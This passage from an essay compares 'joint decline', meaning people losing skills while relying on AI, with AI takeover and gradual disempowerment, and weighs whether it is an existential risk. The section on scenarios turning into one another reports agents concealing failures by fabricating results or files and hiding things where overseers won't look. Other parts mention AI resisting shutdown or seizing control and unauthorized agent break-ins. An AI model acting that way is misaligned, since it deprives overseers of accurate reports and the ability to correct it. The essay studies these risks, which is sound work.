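People also need a reason to recover a lost technique. If the reports about fish are right, Tasmanians found fish revolting, so they had no reason to invent the fishing equipment they lacked. Forster's Vashti similarly stops minding the faults in her music. A society in slow decline could lose its standards along with its skills, and its people then wouldn't feel that anything needed recovering, whereas a blackout would be harder to get used to.

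### What a permanent loss would require

A skill would be lost permanently only if it disappeared worldwide, because otherwise people could relearn it from a country, profession or group of hobbyists that had kept it. AI could make worldwide loss more likely if everyone used similar systems for the same work, since people everywhere might then stop practising at about the same time. But the skill would also have to disappear in places that had avoided AI because of poverty, religion or distrust.

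A skill could be lost because nobody who has it is left to teach it. If a profession stopped training newcomers today, its youngest members would still be alive in 50 years, though out of practice. A decade of decline, as in *Slopworld 2035*, is therefore too short for all of them to die unless something other than old age kills them.

The records would also have to be unusable. They might be stored on computers that no longer work, or survive on paper but make no sense to readers without the background. NNSA's staff were trained scientists, and their records still led them to the wrong material. Someone who had never studied chemistry would have got much less from the same documents.

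Even then, people could rediscover what they had lost. Someone invented each technique without being taught it, and in Park and colleagues' model, people who have almost no skill left can relearn it in less time than they took to lose it. Recovering a whole civilisation's technology would be much harder than recovering one material. The staff who remade Fogbank had electricity and could buy chemicals. People trying to restart a power grid might have to relearn how to make its parts, and the tools for making those parts, without electricity.

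Henrich's model suggests how such people could fail to regain a lost skill. If survivors lived in isolated groups of 300 learners, no group could keep a skill that needed 616, however often someone reinvented it. But if three of these groups began to learn from one another, their 900 learners would be enough to keep the skill. The loss would last only if the groups stayed isolated or the survivors stayed very few.

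## How joint decline differs from takeover and from gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative to a sudden takeover, in which the machines keep working and people lose influence because nobody needs their work any more. People need to recover a lost skill only if the machines that replaced it stop working, which doesn't happen in this scenario.

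### Systems that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more but is easy to overlook, because no society has ever been without it.

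If AI replaced most human work, both protections would weaken. AI would also act more effectively on harmful incentives that already exist, such as the profit in addictive products.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Most people can buy things because they can do useful work. If AI did the work, less money would reach them, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might still be well off while their share of the economy shrank. In a worse case, companies run by AI would outbid people for land and energy.

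Ideas have also depended on people, so a belief that badly harmed the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now slip into the same personality with little prompting. Machine-made text can therefore preserve patterns that models copy easily, as well as erase rare ones.

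States need citizens to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing could depend on its citizens even less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the economy, culture or the state to protect people from the other two can backfire. Suppose that AI takes people's jobs and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies. People then depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on them for tax revenue. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against the taxes. If all three systems drifted away from human interests together, people might be unable to influence anything or even to feed themselves.

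In gradual disempowerment, systems "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". A power grid might run perfectly and supply data centres while households couldn't afford electricity. In joint decline, the grid fails, and both data centres and homes lose power. A family without power might not notice the difference, but in the first case someone could reconnect them because the grid still works.

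Kulveit and colleagues also point out that even cruel regimes have needed people, and that these regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. In joint decline, the machines still depend on people, which gives people bargaining power. For example, electricians can bargain by going on strike as long as no robot can replace them.

### Would a personal AI representative be enough?

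Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that gradual disempowerment would be an existential threat if developers could cheaply build AI that reliably served one person. Each person's AI representative could look after their money, argue for their interests and warn them about changes that would take away their power. Shareholders and politicians want to keep their power, so Greenblatt expects at least some of them to ask for this advice and act on it. He worries more about AI with its own aims or a few people using AI to seize power.

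Kulveit and colleagues include such representatives among their proposed remedies, so the dispute is about whether the representatives would be enough. One of the colleagues replied that loyal representatives might still fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still not trust one another enough to stop. He compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans sincerely speak for the monkeys, but the city keeps growing, and eventually the monkeys can't afford their forest. He wasn't certain, and said it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

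"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that AI will serve institutions more than individuals. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has very little say in how much it collects or how the money is used. An AI system loyal to the tax authority wouldn't necessarily be loyal to the King or to any taxpayer. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that waits for people to consider an AI's advice may lose to one that lets the AI decide.

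Greenblatt's argument is strongest for people who already have power. A billionaire with a capable and loyal AI is unlikely to lose everything by accident. The argument is weaker for someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs, because even an excellent AI representative would have little to bargain with. If a few people kept control and everyone else lost it, Greenblatt would call that a concentration of power, which he considers bad but different from the disempowerment of humanity.

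*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, gives a rough guess that such outcomes are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also says that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and raises the possibility that society could deal with the problems as they emerged.

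Everyone in this dispute assumes that the AI is competent. In joint decline, an AI that represents someone would be getting worse along with everything else, so it could serve that person badly even if it stayed loyal, and the person might not be able to tell. Waiting for problems to emerge also has both an advantage and a drawback, since a blackout is easier to notice than a loss of influence but takes skilled people to fix.

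### The three scenarios compared

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Joint decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI capability required** | Enough to overcome human resistance | Better or cheaper than people at most work | Good enough for people to stop practising |
| **Hostile or misaligned aims** | Misaligned aims, though not hatred | Not needed, but critics disagree | Not needed |
| **Speed** | Possibly very fast | Years or decades | Years of decline, then possibly sudden failures |
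| **Warning signs** | AI that deceives its testers or resists shutdown, or none at all | People earn and decide less while the economy grows | More faults, slower repairs and fewer people who can make them |
| **End state** | AI in control | Working systems that no longer serve people | Broken systems that nobody can repair |
| **Who could still act** | Developers and governments, beforehand | People who still have votes, money or needed skills | Anyone who still has the skills or can relearn them |
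| **Remedies that help** | Alignment, secure testing, limits on dangerous AI | Political rights, shared wealth, international agreements | Practice, training, records, equipment that people can run by hand |

Given the capabilities in the top row, a halt in AI progress would make takeover and gradual disempowerment less likely, but joint decline could still happen with AI that never improved again. Such AI might even make joint decline most likely, because people would have time to lose their skills while the machines still depended on human help.

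Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes harm AI causes by succeeding at something people don't want from harm it causes by failing at something they do want. Takeover is clearly the first kind. Chin classes gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another, which is understandable, because a society can come to depend on AI whether or not the AI works well. Joint decline is harm through failure, so better aims alone wouldn't prevent it.

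Chin compares a takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the army overthrew an elected government six months after the governing coalition had increased its share of the vote. The comparison for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading had spread for years before US share prices collapsed, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion, then recovered by themselves within half an hour. Joint decline could also involve a long period of growing dependence and then an abrupt failure, but without such a recovery.

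Warning signs could be missed in all three scenarios. An AI planning a takeover would have reason to hide its plans. In gradual disempowerment, economic growth and better services could hide people's loss of influence, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex laws have become. The faults in joint decline should be easier to see, unless people get used to them, as Vashti does in Forster's "The Machine Stops".

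People who want to resist a takeover eventually face an opponent that may be more capable than they are. In gradual disempowerment, they face companies and governments that benefit from the new arrangement. Joint decline has no such opponent. A failing grid control system, for example, doesn't resist replacement, and its owners also lose money in a blackout. But even if everyone wants the system repaired, someone has to know how to repair it.

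The remedies also apply at different stages. Chin suggests preventing a sudden loss of control early, by halting the development of a model that is becoming too dangerous. That is difficult for gradual loss of control, because the general abilities that lead to it are mostly useful, so prevention has to happen later, as society adopts AI. The same is true of joint decline, where much depends on how hospitals, power companies and schools use a model after its release.

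### Remedies that conflict

More reliable AI fails less often but, as Park and colleagues found in their simulation, leaves people less skilled. Suppose a control system fails ten times a year and its operators fix each fault in an hour. A better system fails only once a year, but its operators are so out of practice that the repair takes 20 hours. Annual downtime doubles from 10 hours to 20. If the repair took only five hours, downtime would halve. Greater reliability therefore helps as long as repair time grows by a smaller factor than failures fall, which operators can ensure with exercises.

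Robots that could maintain power stations would reduce the risk of joint decline, because machines would depend less on people's skills. But people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, which would make gradual disempowerment more likely. A society worried about both could keep people skilled even after robots could do the work, but it would have to pay for skills it rarely used, and companies would be tempted to cut the cost.

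Human oversight is a common safeguard against takeover, but if an AI agent asks for permission at every step, people tire and begin to approve requests without reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends asking less often, at points where human judgement matters, and having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's. It also proposes planting known errors to check whether anyone notices. Some of these measures make AI slower and more annoying to use, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance.

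Shutting down a dangerous AI is harder when people depend on it. If a hospital can't run without an AI system, a government that wants to switch it off has to weigh the risk of a takeover against the certainty of harming patients. The decision is easier if staff can still do the work themselves, so practising without AI helps against takeover as well as joint decline.

Practicing work without AI has another advantage over most remedies for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limiting AI usually means giving up some of its benefits, which gives companies a reason to evade the limits and countries a reason not to join in. A hospital that trains its staff to work without AI also gives something up, but the training protects its own patients even if no other hospital does the same.

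### How long will machines need people?

Joint decline can happen only while machines depend on people, and in software that dependence is shrinking fast. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that the tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from ones that take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. Programmers also increasingly have AI write tests and check code, which were among the jobs that coding models still needed people to do.

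In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also says that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its employees' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But an automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

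People are still needed enough to slow things down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, an instance of Amdahl's law. The law says that if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, the whole job goes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Suppose that AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at their old speed. The project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, and people's part takes up 71% of the remaining time. If the people lost enough skill to need twice as long, the speed-up would fall to 2.1. Anthropic's actual speed-up is smaller than either figure. In its August 2026 risk report, it described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

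None of these figures covers the physical work that keeps AI running. An AI that led all of Anthropic's research would still need chips from human-run factories and electricity from a grid that people repair. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes that the milestone for the end of this dependence be an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. She explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that if a plague killed everyone, such AI could keep its power plants running, repair what broke and mine the materials to expand.

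Cotra thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated her in Asterisk, is much more sceptical. An automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, puts his estimate at possibly 50 years or more and says he cited the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars.

The longer machines depend on people, the more time there is for joint decline to do lasting damage. If Cotra is right, machines could stop needing electricians by about 2036, when many of today's electricians will still be working and could teach others. If that takes until 2076, nearly everyone who learned a trade before modern AI will have retired or died.

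Machines may also become independent later than they are able to, because people could choose to keep running power stations themselves. And machines could still depend on people for a few tasks after mastering the rest. If robots could do everything in a chip factory except calibrate one instrument, the factory would still need people who could calibrate it. These last skills could be unusually easy to lose, because only a few hundred people worldwide might have them, and Henrich's model of Tasmania suggests that a small group of learners can struggle to keep a difficult skill.

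Once machines need nothing from people, the remaining dangers are takeover and gradual disempowerment. Machines might keep looking after people well, but people would have little power to insist on it.

### How one scenario can turn into another

A loss of human skill could make a takeover easier long before AI systems become independent of people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI to keep AI safe. People can check everything the AI does, which slows the work, or stop checking and give it the power to take over. If the checkers have lost their skills, their checks can slow the work but catch so little that the AI still has that power.

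*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which training makes this worse. Tired overseers may approve plans that merely sound confident, and developers may treat those approvals as evidence of good work. Training on that evidence would reward plans for being easy to skim rather than correct. In some tests, agents have also concealed their failures, for example by making up results or files. An agent that could predict what its overseer wouldn't inspect could hide more serious things there.

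At first this loop resembles joint decline, since people get worse at checking and AI gets worse at its job. But it can also produce very capable AI that is good at avoiding scrutiny, which is closer to the danger of takeover. The unauthorized actions of AI agents in 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test of OpenAI's agents, suggest that AI is becoming more competent rather than declining.

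Gradual disempowerment could turn into joint decline if AI progressed more slowly than people had planned for. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. Suppose that students avoid training as electricians because they expect robots to do the job by 2036, but robots can't do it until 2076. The grid would run short of electricians decades before robots could replace them, even if every AI system worked as well as before. The shortage would then harm those systems too, because they need the grid.

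After a serious failure, a society could restore human skills or rely even more on AI. The US Navy brought back celestial navigation, and the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, because the danger was clear and people knew of an alternative. A power company whose AI causes a blackout may have no experienced operators left to bring back. It could spend years training new ones, or install a better AI system within months.

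The new system might well be the sensible choice, especially for a company whose customers are without power. But if every company made the same choice, each failure would leave people less able to deal with the next. If the new systems were better than the old ones, there would be fewer blackouts and more dependence, and perhaps gradual disempowerment. If they were no better, or also needed experts who no longer existed, the society would be in joint decline.

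Even a successful takeover could end in a breakdown if it came too early. An AI that seized control before it could run mines and power stations itself would have to keep the people who run them alive, trained and willing to work. If it failed, its own hardware would eventually stop working.

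## Is gradual decline an existential risk?

Under Ord's definition, a disaster is existential only if humanity can never recover from it. Joint decline could cause such a disaster directly, if the machines failed and nobody could ever rebuild. It could also do so indirectly, by making it harder to recover from another disaster, such as a war or a pandemic.

### The direct argument

The direct argument has four premises:

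- people all over the world come to rely on AI for essential work;
- they lose the skills they would need to do that work themselves;
- the AI systems fail or get much worse;
- people never recover.

Nobody knows how likely any of these is, but invented figures show how they combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance of worldwide reliance, a 30% chance that the skills then disappear, a 20% chance that the machines then fail, and a 5% chance that people never recover. The chance of an existential catastrophe is

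0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

Each figure is the probability of one premise, given that the earlier premises have come true. The 20%, for example, is the chance that machines fail in a world where few people can maintain them.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the others. The studies of pilots and endoscopists bear on the second premise at most, and they can't show whether a whole society could recover from a breakdown.

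With these figures, there is a 3% chance of a terrible breakdown. How much of that 3% is existential depends entirely on the last premise:

| Chance that people never recover | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.5% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 500. By comparison, making worldwide reliance certain would only double the answer.

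The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, suggests that people would probably rebuild in time even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who thinks a collapse would be permanent has to explain why. One possible reason, based on Henrich's model, is that survivors might live in groups too small and isolated to keep difficult skills. The recovery of Fogbank is evidence against permanent loss, but the staff who managed it lived in a country where everything else still worked.

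A low total is not very reassuring either, because the reasoning behind it could be wrong. Bostrom notes that this kind of error often matters more than the estimated risk when the estimate concerns new technology or complicated social changes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the four premises leave out something important, and that the true risk would then be 3%. This possibility contributes 0.3 percentage points, twice the original estimate of 0.15%. A mistake in the other direction could lower the risk by at most 0.15 points.

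### The indirect argument

Decline could also be a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one. If a solar storm destroyed much of the world's electrical equipment, a society with plenty of people who could repair the grid and run it by hand would have a good chance of recovering. Its chances would be worse if it had left this work to AI, because its data centres would have lost power too.

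The calculation is

added risk = chance of a shock × rise in the chance of no recovery.

Using invented figures again, if there is a 10% chance of a shock this bad, and lost skills raise the chance of no recovery from 1% to 5%, the added risk is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

The 0.4 points from the indirect argument can't be compared directly with the 0.15% from the direct argument, because the 0.4 points apply only if people have already lost their skills. In that case, the direct argument gives a risk of 1% (0.2 × 0.05). If the chance of losing the skills is 15% (0.5 × 0.3), the indirect argument adds only 0.06 points overall.

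The indirect argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require AI to get worse. A solar storm can shut down an excellent system as easily as a poor one. The argument is therefore about enfeeblement in general, and joint decline is only one form of enfeeblement. Joint decline would make recovery even harder, because any AI that survived the storm would give poor advice on rebuilding. A good AI that survived could make recovery easier than it is today.

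AI might also prevent some shocks, for instance by detecting a new disease early. To cancel out the loss of skill in this example, it would have to cut the chance of a shock from 10% to 2%, since 2% × 5% equals 10% × 1%.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish a hazard, such as a storm, from a society's vulnerabilities and from its exposure, meaning the points at which the hazard meets those vulnerabilities. They think that when a complex system such as civilisation collapses, vulnerability and exposure may contribute more to existential risk than hazards do. They call a vulnerability "passive" if it exists because people failed to act. Lost skills fit this description because people can lose them without deciding to.

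### Where decline fits among existential catastrophes

In an earlier classification, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished four kinds of existential catastrophe:

- **bangs**, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster;
- **crunches**, in which people survive but permanently lose the chance to become "posthuman", with abilities far beyond those of people today;
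- **shrieks**, in which humanity becomes posthuman, but only in a very narrow form that leaves out most of what is desirable;
- **whimpers**, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

Joint decline would count as a "whimper" only if civilisation had already become posthuman. If people forgot how to run their power stations in 2060 and never relearned it, this would be a "crunch" instead. *Existential risk*, a summary of these classes on the Alignment Forum, gives other examples of crunches, such as running out of resources or a government ending technological development.

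In 2013, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning nearly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. He calls it permanent stagnation if humanity survives but never reaches this level. Joint decline could lead to any of the three forms of permanent stagnation.

In an unrecovered collapse, people lose much of their technology and never get it back. This is the outcome that the direct argument describes.

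In plateauing, progress stops far below technological maturity, though perhaps somewhat above today's level, and nothing has to break down. People and mediocre AI could sustain each other forever without either being able to make discoveries. Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe even if everyone had enough to eat. Readers who don't think humanity must reach technological maturity may find that hard to accept. Bostrom thought rapid technological change made a plateau look less imminent.

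Recurrent collapse is an endless cycle in which civilisation falls and people rebuild it. Bostrom says this would need an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy civilisation without killing everyone and likely to return after each recovery. Joint decline might be such a cause. It would probably leave survivors, and if their descendants built AI again, they would have the same reasons to rely on it. But they might also remember what happened, as Forster's Kuno expects.

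Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. After an AI takeover, someone might therefore argue that capable machines were carrying on humanity's future, although Bostrom warns that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee anything of value. This argument doesn't apply when people and AI systems decline together, because the machines are failing too.

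### Small failures that add up

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this description overlooks disasters that build up gradually. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

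Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices, even fridges.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust one another, which makes order harder to restore. AI faults that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

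The loss of human skills plays almost no role in this story, and AI systems even maintain themselves. The story has the same structure as the indirect argument, since the damage makes society fragile and a shock then brings it down.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one place can quickly affect everyone, as Covid-19 did. This explains well how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. The world economy did recover from the pandemic.

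Joint decline could explain why a society fails to recover from a disaster. Riots and wars eventually end, and a country with enough engineers can then repair its grid. If it had lost those engineers years earlier, the end of the fighting wouldn't be enough to restore power.

### Losing autonomy to machines that work

Krook argues that decline can be existential even if the machines never fail, because losing autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, is a harm that no reward could make up for. He compares people looked after by a benevolent AI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery claimed to see. Even if such people felt content, he says, they would have lost something essential.

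Krook takes seriously the case for letting machines decide. Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and some people now ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook imagines that if they did stop, a car programmed to protect people from harm might refuse to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

The example shows the weakness of Krook's argument as well as its appeal. Many people would give up driving to avoid a serious injury and wouldn't feel they had lost their humanity. Krook worries about people giving up every decision, but someone who lets a car choose the route can still choose where to live and whom to marry.

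He is also unclear about whether the decline would be permanent. He calls it "irrevocable", but later says only that people might take a long time to relearn how to decide for themselves. He compares this to the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs for 13 years, but that conservatorship ended.

Krook's best reason to expect permanence is that institutions would come to resist human decisions once AI made better ones. A bank might refuse to lend to someone who had ignored its AI's advice. For joint decline to be permanent, institutions would have to keep insisting on AI after its decisions had become worse. They might if nobody could tell the difference, but every visible failure would be a reason to change the rules.

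### Resistance, conflict and differences between countries

Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of gradual disaster leave out most of what people do when their lives get worse. He says the two he examines closely, Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment, include only reinforcing feedback, in which each bad change makes the next one more likely. In his view, they leave out feedback that works against the change, as when job losses provoke protests that lead to new laws.

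Jedlička gives several examples of people resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and some opponents of AI have tried to sabotage it by corrupting training data. Jedlička also notes that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

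AI would not spread evenly either. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over it. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could change society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". If enough people believe a prediction of disaster and act on it, they may prevent the disaster.

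This criticism applies more strongly to joint decline than to the scenarios Jedlička discusses, because people have a reason to stop using a machine that gets worse. But they can stop only if they notice the decline and have another way to get the work done.

Resistance may also protect jobs better than it protects skills. If a union stops a studio from replacing its writers, there will still be people who can write. But the Polish endoscopists kept their jobs and had a tool that made their work easier, so they had no reason to strike over any skill they lost.

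Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would lead to a good outcome. He imagines people whose livelihoods depend on AI defending it against people it has harmed, and says that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also admits that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had little lasting effect, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His argument makes a smooth worldwide decline seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out a decline with riots.

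### Would there be time to correct course?

Even a slow decline may not be stopped in time. Jedlička observes that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns of survivorship bias, since only people whose societies survived can look back and report an escape. Some harms also become visible only after people depend on what causes them. For example, whole economies already ran on fossil fuels by the time the effects on the climate were clear.

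The time available to recover depends on whether the people or the machines decline first. Suppose electricians stop training apprentices because AI has taken over their work. The youngest are 25 and will retire at 65, and it takes five years to train a new one, so the trade can restart training at any time in the next 35 years. If the AI begins to fail after 20 years, there are still plenty of electricians to teach the trade. If it works perfectly for 40 years and then fails, the warning comes too late because all the electricians have retired, though some might still help.

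Early failures are therefore useful as a warning, though regular tests of people's unaided skills could give one without any failure.

### Competitors who keep their skills

One could argue that competition would preserve human skills because countries differ, though none of these writers does. If one country kept its skills and another lost them, the skilled country would cope better when the machines failed. Others would copy it, or it would take their customers and perhaps their territory.

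Competition rewards reliance on AI for as long as the AI works. Suppose a power company spends 5% of its yearly revenue on keeping operators who can run the grid by hand. A rival saves this money but loses a full year's revenue whenever its AI breaks down. If breakdowns happen every 15 years, the careful company spends 75% of a year's revenue between them, which is less than its rival loses. If they happen every 30 years, it spends 150%, which is more. Even if breakdowns happen every 15 years, the careful company might go bankrupt before its rival's first one.

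Competition protects skills best where an enemy is likely to cause the failure. The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation because an opponent could attack its satellites when it needed them most. Hospitals face less of this pressure because they have no opponent waiting for their AI to fail.

### People who stayed outside

Some groups would probably never come to rely on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that because people live in many different places and circumstances, anyone who predicts that a disaster will kill all of them has to explain why none could adapt. Forster's Homeless are a fictional example.

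This is a strong objection to the idea that joint decline could cause extinction, but a weaker one to the idea that it could cause permanent collapse. A farming community that avoided AI for religious reasons would still know how to grow food, but probably not how to make an electrical transformer or an antibiotic.

Outsiders would still make recovery considerably more likely. Their descendants could spend centuries rediscovering what others had lost, and the collapse would be permanent only if every such attempt failed.

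### Bad for a thousand years

In 2002, Bostrom classed a worldwide "dark age" as endurable rather than existential, provided that it ended. He classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years the same way, but stressed that "endurable" doesn't mean acceptable.

Bostrom's later classification separates harm that affects many generations from harm that affects all or almost all of them. Joint decline that lasted a thousand years would belong to the first group. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a thousand years is a millionth of the time left, which is why Bostrom distinguishes such a setback, however terrible, from the loss of the whole future.

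*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high". It criticizes his scheme for putting mass suffering and violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category if humanity survives them. That objection would make sense to someone born in the fourth century of the decline, because nobody alive then would live to see the recovery.

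But using one word for both cases would hide a difference between them. After a thousand-year decline, people could still have almost all of the future they would otherwise have had. It seems clearer to call the decline a catastrophe and argue that catastrophes of this size deserve far more attention than they get.

### Would calling it existential help?

For Bostrom, whether decline meets the definition of existential risk is closely linked to how much effort it deserves. If Earth can support at least a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. His proposed rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He adds that altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that do less good.

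On this reasoning, it matters enormously whether gradual decline counts as an existential risk. If the direct argument's estimate of 0.15% were right, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth 1.5 trillion lives, while preventing a temporary collapse would be worth far less.

*Summary*, a forum post about the paper "High risk, low reward", describes a model with a very different conclusion. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing the risk for this century alone raises it to v/r, so the gain is exactly v, the value of one century. If r is 20%, the value of the future rises from 4v to 5v.

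This result depends on the risk being the same in every century. If the risk is 20% this century but only 1% in each later one, removing this century's risk raises the value of the future from 80v to 100v, a gain equal to the value of 20 centuries. Classifying a catastrophe as existential is therefore not enough to determine how important it is to prevent, because that depends partly on how safe humanity would be afterwards.

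Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give "equal attention" to how social harms build up into existential threats. She thinks the usual division between existential and social risks leaves dangerous gaps, because the people who study one rarely study the other. As an example of this division, she cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the ethical problems raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru weren't as "existentially serious" as his own concerns. Kasirzadeh proposes central control over the most advanced AI, combined with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Such a network could detect that hospitals, airlines and power companies were all losing skills at once.

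According to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, some people who work professionally on existential risk reserve the term for events that would lead directly to extinction or have other obvious long-term consequences. Gradual decline would fit this narrower definition poorly. It would fit more easily under a broader idea of global catastrophic risk that the organisation describes, which ranges from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation.

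A practical reason to keep the term narrow is that it can't help people decide what to work on first if it covers every harm that might become permanent. Money that might have gone towards preventing a takeover or an engineered pandemic could instead go to a problem whose most important premise has little evidence behind it.

The size of a risk also doesn't settle how much effort it deserves. In 2002, Bostrom wrote that a risk is more serious if people can change its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sum of money could either reduce a 5% risk of takeover by one hundredth of its size or halve a 0.15% risk of permanent decline. The money would remove 0.05 percentage points in the first case and 0.075 in the second. Preventing decline could be the better use of the money even though takeover is over 30 times more likely.

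Many measures against decline, such as practice without AI, are worth having whether or not anyone calls the risk existential. The label matters more for measures that do little good in ordinary times, such as printing instructions for rebuilding a power grid and storing them where a war wouldn't destroy them. Few people would pay for that unless they thought a permanent collapse was possible.
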